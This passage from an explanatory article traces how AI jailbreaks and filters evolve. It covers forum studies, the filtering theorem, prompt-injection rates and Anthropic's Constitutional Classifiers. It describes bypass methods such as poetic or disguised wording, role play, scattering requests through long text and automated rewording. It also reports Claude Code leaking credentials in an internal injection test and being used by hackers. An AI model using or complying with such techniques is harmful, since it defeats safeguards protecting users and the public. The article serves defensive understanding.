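| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The first column is high because the model answered most questions about politics, law and money without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, it answered 5% of the questions without a jailbreak and 52% with an average jailbreak in March. The success rate barely changed between March and June, so any changes OpenAI made in those months had little effect on these prompts as a group, even if they stopped particular wordings.

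By November, adding a well-known jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer than asking directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when a jailbreak came first. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Old prompts mostly failed when pasted unchanged, but automatic rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, usually within four attempts. The average jailbreak's success rate recovered only to between 27% and 39%, well below its level in March.

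The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models, which suggests that users were responding to the changes. However, longer prompts were not reliably more successful. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. They studied universal jailbreaks, each of which works for most of the requests a safeguard is meant to stop, and collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its miss rate rose sharply, but it still caught about 94% of the new jailbreaks, so most of them must have resembled earlier ones.

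To keep the classifier up to date, the researchers retrained it each week on new requests that it had labelled itself, without any human checking the labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with false positives at 0.1%. The method works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a classifier that fails to recognise a new kind of jailbreak will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. For those cases the researchers built a second detector. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it, tries the jailbreak on questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks but caught some new types that the classifier missed.

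Piet and colleagues assumed that the attackers didn't know about the classifier or weren't trying to beat it, so their results show how fast shared jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as fashion and AI companies' patches. An attacker who adapted prompts by testing them against the classifier would presumably have made it obsolete sooner.

By 2025 most shared jailbreaks seem to have failed on current models. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks from online communities, found success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. It used different models and tests from the 2023 study, so a direct comparison with that study's 69% would overstate the change, but the difference is so large that some of it is probably real.

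### The position in 2026

People who design their own attacks gave the New York Times a much worse outlook in May 2026. Its article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, describes Italian researchers who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing harmful requests as poetry. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said that almost any change of style could work. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who also runs an AI security company, said that determined people could get past the safeguards, "sometimes without significant effort".

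The article also mentions a test in which the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their prompts about misinformation succeeded every time on models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on those from Google and OpenAI. Researchers in Australia got a commercial model to plan a disinformation campaign about a political party, with visuals and hashtags, by presenting the task as a simulation.

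These results are consistent with the low success rates in *PrompTrend*. Developers have had time to see a public jailbreak, while a researcher can write a new one and revise it until it works. The safeguard cycle would produce roughly this gap in success rates if patches stopped known prompts but left similar ones usable.

Anthropic answered that Claude has several layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." The article mostly covers refusal training, with little about separate filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so the experiments it reports are weaker evidence about those filters. Companies also watch for suspicious accounts, which is how Anthropic found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The monitoring worked, but only after the hackers had got Claude to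 help them.

Some of the responses in the article avoid the cycle by restricting access to the model, which leaves people without access no filter to probe. Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos model to only a small number of organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI restricted similar technology. With open-weight models, by contrast, users can remove the trained refusals with very little effort using a tool called Heretic. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that a job that had been very complicated a year earlier now needed only a phone.

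Anthropic later continued the pattern of AI Dungeon and Bing Chat when it narrowed the broad biology block on Fable 5.

### Who finds workarounds, and who keeps them secret

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts sharing jailbreaks, of which 632 shared only one. Another 28 kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

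*Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on interviews with 28 of the most active people, held in December 2022 and January 2023, when the hobby was new. They included professors, an artist, security testers and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for the activity; six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. They built on each other's prompts and were careful about credit, and one man insisted that he had only collected other people's examples. All of them said that they meant no harm. The paper notes that people were unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview. The study had also recruited people who shared their work openly.

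Reputation matters to many hobbyists. The Reddit user who wrote version 5 of DAN told Business Insider that it was "just a fun task", and that part of the interest was seeing how popular the post would be compared with other DAN authors' posts. Hobbyists who want an audience have to publish their prompts, and developers can then see what to patch. Jailbreak Chat, a website from early 2023, let visitors vote for the prompts that worked best. This gave developers a ranked list of what to fix, and the site later provided much of the data used by Piet and colleagues. Fortune (2023) described its community as a mix of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. The site's founder, Alex Albert, later joined Anthropic, much as some iPhone jailbreakers joined Apple.

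Developers also pay people to look for workarounds before the public finds them. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Its first bug bounty programme, a month later, paid for ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. But in August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that would make its newest systems answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Apple's highest basic reward for an iPhone flaw is 80 times OpenAI's offer. The difference may be because AI jailbreaks are easier to find, or worth less to other buyers, or both.

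Academics have different reasons. The researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) wanted to fill technical gaps, watch how ordinary users attack chatbots, or repair the weaknesses afterwards, and some were responding to pressure from their organisations. The study links their choices to the value machine-learning researchers place on novelty and measurable performance. A new jailbreak can be publishable whether or not anyone would use it, so academics would probably keep producing workarounds for some time even if developers stopped patching. The interviewees also complained that most research tests a single prompt, although real conversations go back and forth.

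According to The Spokesman-Review, other people keep new jailbreaks secret so that they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. One family of jailbreaks in the 2023 forum study took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and its users had explicitly asked each other not to post it in public. The person who wrote DAN version 5 was working on a prompt so "extreme" that it might never be released.

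The cycle is hard to measure because some people keep their jailbreaks private. Forum studies count only shared jailbreaks, which developers are most likely to have patched. A private jailbreak may last much longer, but its holder can't show it to many others without risking a patch. Bounty programmes also keep jailbreaks secret, but participants report them to the developer. OpenAI's biology programme, for example, made participants sign a confidentiality agreement.

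## The argument that every filter will be bypassed

A list of known jailbreaks can't show that the next filter will fail too, however long the list gets. People who expect every filter to fail therefore argue from what filters and attackers have in common. Put together, their arguments rest on five premises:

1. People can word a request in a limitless number of ways.
2. The filter has less computing power than the model it guards.
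3. An attacker can see how the filter behaves before choosing the next move.
4. An attacker can keep trying.
5. One success is enough.

Every filter probably has a workaround, because a request can be worded in endless ways and filters have limited computing power. Attackers get feedback and can keep trying, so somebody is likely to find the workaround, and a single success may be enough.

### Endless wordings

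The blog essay *Chatbots* argues that the list of things that can go wrong with a general-purpose chatbot is endless, because the chatbot has to answer whatever anyone asks. Developers can keep adding prohibitions, but the essay calls covering every possible failure "a mathematical impossibility".

Vassilev (2025), a scientist at a US government institute, has tried to support this argument mathematically. He starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Gregory Chaitin later restated this result for programs that check proofs. For any such program, there is a true statement it will never accept, whatever proof it is given. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as the finite set of rules and concludes that some prompt will always get past them. Adding a rule against that prompt produces another finite set, which some other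 prompt will get past.

An endless supply of wordings doesn't by itself mean that one will get past a filter. A list of forbidden wordings could never be complete, but a trained classifier detects features that many wordings share. The classifier that Piet and colleagues did not retrain still caught about 94% of new jailbreaks after nine months, so people were apparently inventing new wordings much faster than new kinds of jailbreak.

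Vassilev's proof doesn't rest on counting alone, but it guarantees only that at least one prompt gets through. NIST, his employer, points out in its announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, that the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt. If one wording in a trillion worked and an attacker tried one per second at random, the search would take about 32,000 years on average. Real attackers instead use wordings that nearly worked to decide what to try next. Logic can't establish how quickly they succeed, so that has to be measured in experiments.

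*Chatbots* proposes narrowing the task. A bank's chatbot can reject any question that isn't about banking, which leaves far fewer requests to worry about. One reader objected that even banking has no clear boundary, because a customer who asks why the bank refused a loan may want an answer that draws on credit law and economic trends.

### Less computing power than the model

A filter has to be quick because users are waiting, and it has to use little compute because it runs on every request. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes how this restricts the filter to a fairly shallow analysis, while the model behind it can reason at length. The model may therefore find a meaning in a request that the filter did not have time to work out.

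But recognising a harmful answer may take much less work than writing one. Most people can check a finished sudoku far faster than they can solve one. An output filter checks an answer that the model has already written, so even a small filter might spot weapon instructions that it could never have produced.

Developers can also use computing power selectively, as Kramár and colleagues did when they ran a lightweight check first and sent only the uncertain cases to a full language model. This helps only if the first check flags the request, and it may miss a well-disguised one.

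### The filtering theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this difference in computing power. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), was published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The proof uses tools from cryptography, and co-author Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work in that field.

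The main result concerns an input filter, which either rejects a prompt or passes it to the model. Its designers can train it on data and on the model's replies to test prompts, but once in use it has no access to the model's internals and runs significantly faster than the model. A filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless, so the theorem requires the filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability. Ball and colleagues represent ordinary prompts by a generator, G, that produces a wide variety of harmless requests.

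The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of calculation that more computers can't speed up. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that either exists, but much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind. A quantum computer could break the original 1996 time-lock puzzle, but some newer designs rely on a problem that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

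Under these assumptions, for any such G there is a model, M′, and a second generator, G′, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. Running G′ takes about as long as running G, so the attacker needs no unusual computing power. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the two generators' prompts apart. In symbols, for every such filter F:

|Pr(F accepts a prompt from G) − Pr(F accepts a prompt from G′)| ≈ 0

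A filter that lets through 99% of the harmless prompts will therefore let through about 99% of the harmful ones. Better training data can't fix this, because the result covers every filter with so little computing power, regardless of how it was trained. Ball and colleagues prove something similar for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, but only for the kinds of rewriting that a text watermark (a hidden statistical mark showing which model wrote a text) could survive.

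Their theorem about output filters gives the filter more power, letting it see both the prompt and the answer and do more computation than the model. Filtering is still difficult because the theorem uses a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either of them has. For any model M and prompt x, there is another model, M′, whose answers to x are harmful by some such measure, although no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's answers.

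Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plainly written bomb-making instructions are much closer to that easy case than to the business plan.

The 2025 version also considers a model that cooperates with attackers, for instance by sharing a secret key with them. Input filters then fail even if they have more computing power than the model, and the proof relies on weaker assumptions. Ball and colleagues say such cooperation may be uncommon now.

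### What the theorem leaves open

The input theorem proves that filtering fails for at least one model, but not for every model, or for Claude or Gemini in particular. Ball and colleagues designed M′ for the proof and concede that its behavior is contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* omits this distinction and says that the results should hold for any filter-based system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful about related results, arguing that no general procedure is likely to certify AI systems for open-ended use but that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

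A regulator might want a single filter that works on any company's model without looking inside it. The theorem rules that out, because one counterexample is enough to show that a filter doesn't work on every model. A company that filters its own model has an easier job, since it knows what it built.

Ball and colleagues also reply that weaknesses which look artificial have often turned out to be real. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that move digital currency automatically. The flaw seemed far-fetched until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theft is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but one case doesn't show how often such weaknesses become practical.

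The argument has some experimental support. In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. But Fairoze told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover their prompts, and a developer could train a filter to catch them.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters that anyone can download on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and Google's ShieldGemma 79%. A better classifier might catch the same prompts, so these poor results are evidence about these two filters more than about filters in general.

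Whether the theorem applies also depends on how much weaker the filter is than the model. According to Ball and colleagues, the model usually gets t steps and the filter gets t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is one half, the filter gets a million steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power may not be weak enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem doesn't cover probes because they use the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering requires access to those internals and computing power comparable to the model's. They don't prove that a filter with both would succeed, so the theorem doesn't settle how useful probes are.

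### Watching the filter

A developer has to choose a filter before knowing what attackers will try, while an attacker can send a prompt, see whether the filter blocks it, and adjust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to beat. This is a fair test of a claim that a defence is secure, but it doesn't show what an unskilled attacker could do in a few hours.

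A developer that runs its own filter can also watch attackers, because they can't test it in private. Anyone who wants to study ChatGPT's filter must send each trial prompt to OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The search triggered many flags, so the institute suggests monitoring batches of requests as well as individual ones. Developers can also give attackers less information, for example by never showing users a classifier's score.

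These countermeasures don't work for filters that anyone can download, since an attacker can test those in private. An attacker might also develop a workaround on a poorly monitored service and then use it on a better monitored one. Vassilev warns in the NIST announcement that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in other systems that share it.

### Repeated attempts

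If each attempt to bypass a filter succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and about 95% for 3,000. For any fixed p above zero, it approaches 100% as n grows. If a developer halves p, an attacker needs only about twice as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

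Rate limits slow an attacker down, but account bans can change the outcome. Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who keeps trying until banned then has a p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)) chance of succeeding first, or about 2%, and would use about 51 accounts on average before one succeeded. Getting that many accounts is a nuisance if they are free and anonymous, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a different person's identity document.

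*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses bans in this way. The developer checks customers' identities so that banned users can't easily return, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what an amateur might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, so p changes while the attacker works.

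### Measured rates for prompt injection

Real attempts aren't independent either. Some of the clearest public data concern prompt injection attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. In these attacks, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, to try to make it do something its user never wanted.

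Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, and 100 adaptive attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher success rates for very strong attacks on an earlier model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for one attempt and for 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table shows the rate that the formula for independent attempts predicts from the single-attempt rate.

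| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |

The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Within each row, though, repetition helped the attackers less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to hijack than others. Suppose 95 tasks out of 100 are completely safe and attacks on the other five succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts per task succeed on only 4.3% of the tasks, and more attempts can't raise that above 5%.

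The figures for Opus 4.7 can't show whether this happened, because 0.1% is rounded. A true rate of 0.055% would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts, which matches the measurement. The result for Opus 4.5 is more informative, since 63% is far below the 99.2% expected from independent attempts. Even so, a 63% success rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker.

None of these percentages is a jailbreak rate. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who can read every reply and immediately reword the request. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what the agent did with them, and the developer may have no account to ban.

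In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a prompt that included a request to send confidential login details to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences against prompt injection are designed to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and internet addresses the tool could reach would have stopped the leak.

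### When one success is not enough

One successful bypass is enough to cause some harms. A single hijacked agent can leak a password, and one fake nude picture can humiliate somebody. One bypass is less likely to be enough for a novice who wants to build a weapon, because the project has many steps and the novice will probably need help with most of them.

If each useful answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, a project that needs 30 answers takes 30,000. Clymer and colleagues therefore judge safeguards by how many harmful requests skilled testers can complete in a given time. The requests have to be representative of a real project. A tester who gets one answer after a week of work has proved that the safeguards can fail, but has made little progress on the project.

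A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, since the attacker has to find it only once. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI offered bounties for universal jailbreaks in particular. The attacker still has to send all 30 requests, and each gives the developer another chance to notice. If later checks have only a 10% chance of catching each request, the chance that all 30 go unnoticed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This calculation also assumes independence, but a check that misses the first request may miss the rest for the same reason.

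### Why a bypassable filter may still be useful

The opinion piece in Fair Observer that compares AI to the ocean says there are ways around OpenAI's safeguards for users who talk about suicide. It concludes that either guardrails won't work or the AI won't, but shortly before that its author admits that a softer guardrail would "make disaster less likely, but not prevent it". Most safeguards are meant to make disaster less likely. Someone in distress usually isn't trying to defeat a filter, so showing that person a crisis line number may help even if anyone determined to avoid the message can do so.

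Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. For example, when Anthropic tested its browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 8.0% of attempts with no added safeguards and on 1.4% with improved safeguards.

A safeguard that attackers always get past eventually can still be worth having if getting past it takes long enough. Clymer and colleagues compare the time an AI system would save an attacker with the time the attacker would spend evading its safeguards. Suppose a project takes 40 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unprotected chatbot. If getting past the filters takes 15 weeks, the chatbot saves the attacker only five weeks. If it takes 25 weeks, the attacker would finish sooner without the chatbot.

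Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many people would put in that much time. This is the same reasoning as in the window screen comparison, except that effort is measured in weeks, and a published workaround could likewise cut the 25 weeks to an afternoon. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and has to fix a weakness, or restrict access, before the estimated risk passes a fixed limit. They use one month as a placeholder for how long that would take. The estimates also depend on experts' guesses about how much time attackers would spend, and those guesses are hard to check.

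People who accept that perfect filters are impossible often aim to make bypassing them harder. Vassilev told NIST that the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. A UK government researcher says in *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever will probably be too hard, and that making persistent malicious access harder is more realistic.

Attackers' resources vary enormously. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A government that wanted the same answers could spend thousands of times as much and employ people to look for workarounds full time. Account bans and 25 weeks of extra work probably wouldn't stop it.

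## Patches for one workaround and patches for a whole kind

The more workarounds a patch closes, the more work it makes for the next attacker. The narrowest patch stops one wording, such as the exact text of a jailbreak posted on Reddit. A broader patch stops a family of jailbreaks, meaning the same trick reworded, translated or attached to another question. The broadest also stops kinds of jailbreak that nobody had seen when the developer made the patch. Researchers say a patch generalises when it stops more than its original target.

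Testing a patched filter on attacks that played no part in making the patch shows how widely the patch works. If a share *a* of those attacks succeeded before the patch and a share *b* succeeds afterwards, the patch has removed 1 − *b*/*a* of the successes. The same patch might remove 99% of successes for attacks that use the known wording, 60% for variants of that wording and none for a new kind of attack. The comparison is fair only if the filter blocks about as many legitimate requests as before, because a filter that blocked everything would remove 100% in all three tests.

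### From blocked phrases to generated variants

The quickest patch is to block a phrase used in the jailbreak. A developer can do this in minutes, and the block rarely affects other users, but people can get around it just by changing the phrase, as they did with the early ChatGPT role-play prompts.

Retraining on reported jailbreaks usually blocks more variants, because a trained model learns features that several wordings share, but it can still miss part of the family. OpenAI apparently taught its system to recognise known jailbreaks in late 2023, but automatic rewording restored some of their success. Similarly, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that when Anthropic trained a model to refuse the attacks that had beaten it, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

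A developer can also try to guess the rewordings in advance. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known jailbreak methods. They took as few as one successful example of each method and asked a language model to summarise how the method worked and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They used the resulting variants, about 1,000 per method, to update the defences of three models, including GPT-4o. They then tested the defences against new attacks of the same types and against altered versions that the updates had not included.

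The best of their five defences retrained a classifier on the variants. Given one real example of each attack method, it cut successful attacks of the same types by 99.6% and successful attacks using the altered versions by 93.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts barely rose. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the real examples, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants.

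Another of the five was a more sophisticated form of phrase-blocking. A language model wrote text patterns and refined them until they caught the jailbreaks but let a set of harmless prompts through. These patterns cut attacks of the same type more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the classifier did.

The 93.6% figure measures protection against families of jailbreaks. The researchers chose the alterations and did not test a seventh method unlike the other six. They also warn that attackers who know how a developer generates variants may design jailbreaks to exploit that process.

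Rapid response also can't begin until somebody notices a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. That may be soon enough if the user needs many more answers, but it is too late if one answer is enough to cause harm. People who keep a jailbreak private and use it sparingly also give the developer few examples to copy.

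### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can instead start from the content it wants to block and consider the attacker's methods later. Anthropic does this with its Constitutional Classifiers, named after their "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. The constitution allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues described the first version in January 2025. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the results and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also uses a model to invent new attacks, and adds harmless requests written by contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new training data without collecting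 examples by hand.

The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the system can't take back text that a user has already read, the later stages of training use the highest estimate so far rather than the latest one.

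Anthropic invited 405 of 800 outside applicants to test a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and most could resubmit after learning which answers had passed.

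None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard. When Anthropic required the full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading, either with questions so vague that they looked harmless or with answers so long that they happened to include the expected terms.

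The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then trained a more selective version on rules about chemical weapons alone and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86%, with only Claude's own training as a defense, to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

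The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Their methods included role play and disguised wording, so the classifiers did not fully block even some well-known kinds of workaround.

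Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated repeat offenders and patched the workarounds they found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has longer than a week and may have more to gain than a $20,000 prize.

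The programmer Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked participants for a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic replies that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a weapons project. If the best participant's 60% success rate applied independently to each step, the chance of getting full answers to ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and someone with training may need help with only two or three of them. Willison's criticism therefore matters most for skilled attackers and for harms that require only one answer.

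### The 2026 successor

Further testing uncovered two weaknesses in the first version. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text. Others had Claude answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The disguises also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one such attack and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the wide range suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

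They replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. In the final system the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier and keeps a say in the result:

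final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
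| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. But these counts are small. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme doesn't prove much either. Paid participants found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

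The evidence on cost is much firmer. Anthropic advertises a fortyfold saving over the expensive second system, which works out to a nearly 29-fold saving over the first version. If the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, the final one adds about 0.8%, which fits the company's figure of roughly 1%.

The new design explains less of the fall in refusals than the usual comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests. Anthropic also rebuilt the first version with a stricter limit on false positives, and the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

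### Probes and attacks they were not trained on

A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it is trained on examples that each have one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If the probe had to predict the label from every token, it would learn to treat those openings as suspicious. To avoid this, Anthropic averages the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, then gives each position t a training weight proportional to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score. The positions with the highest averaged scores get most of the weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless.

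On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, this probe did almost as well as a separate classifier. The two together did better than either alone, likely in part because they made different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

Google's work on Gemini shows more clearly how far a probe generalises, because Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on several kinds of attack missing from the training data. A simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely affects the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Training on very long prompts would have helped, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

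The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and outputs the highest one. They trained it only on shorter prompts and conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed.

| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
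| Short requests | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests that a model rewrote as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The new design solved the length problem and generalised well to published jailbreaks. It still missed 42% of requests that another model had worked into a story, even though that model had only one try at each. A full language model missed half as many, perhaps because it can follow the story. Google therefore has good reason to send uncertain cases to such a model. This two-step check cost about a fiftieth as much as checking everything with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

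The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probes. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an existing design and the best performance the researchers thought possible. Defenders can automate part of the search for broader patches, much as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks.

### Several layers and what they cost

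If no single patch covers every kind of attack, a developer can combine several that fail in different ways. Suppose three independent filters each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 0.1% of legitimate requests. An attack succeeds only if all three miss it, which happens 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. A legitimate request has to pass all three, so the share wrongly blocked is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%.

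Real layers aren't fully independent, since a well-disguised prompt may get past all of them, but they can still help a great deal. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their 2025 test. About 14% succeeded against Claude's trained refusals alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with the answer classifier added too.

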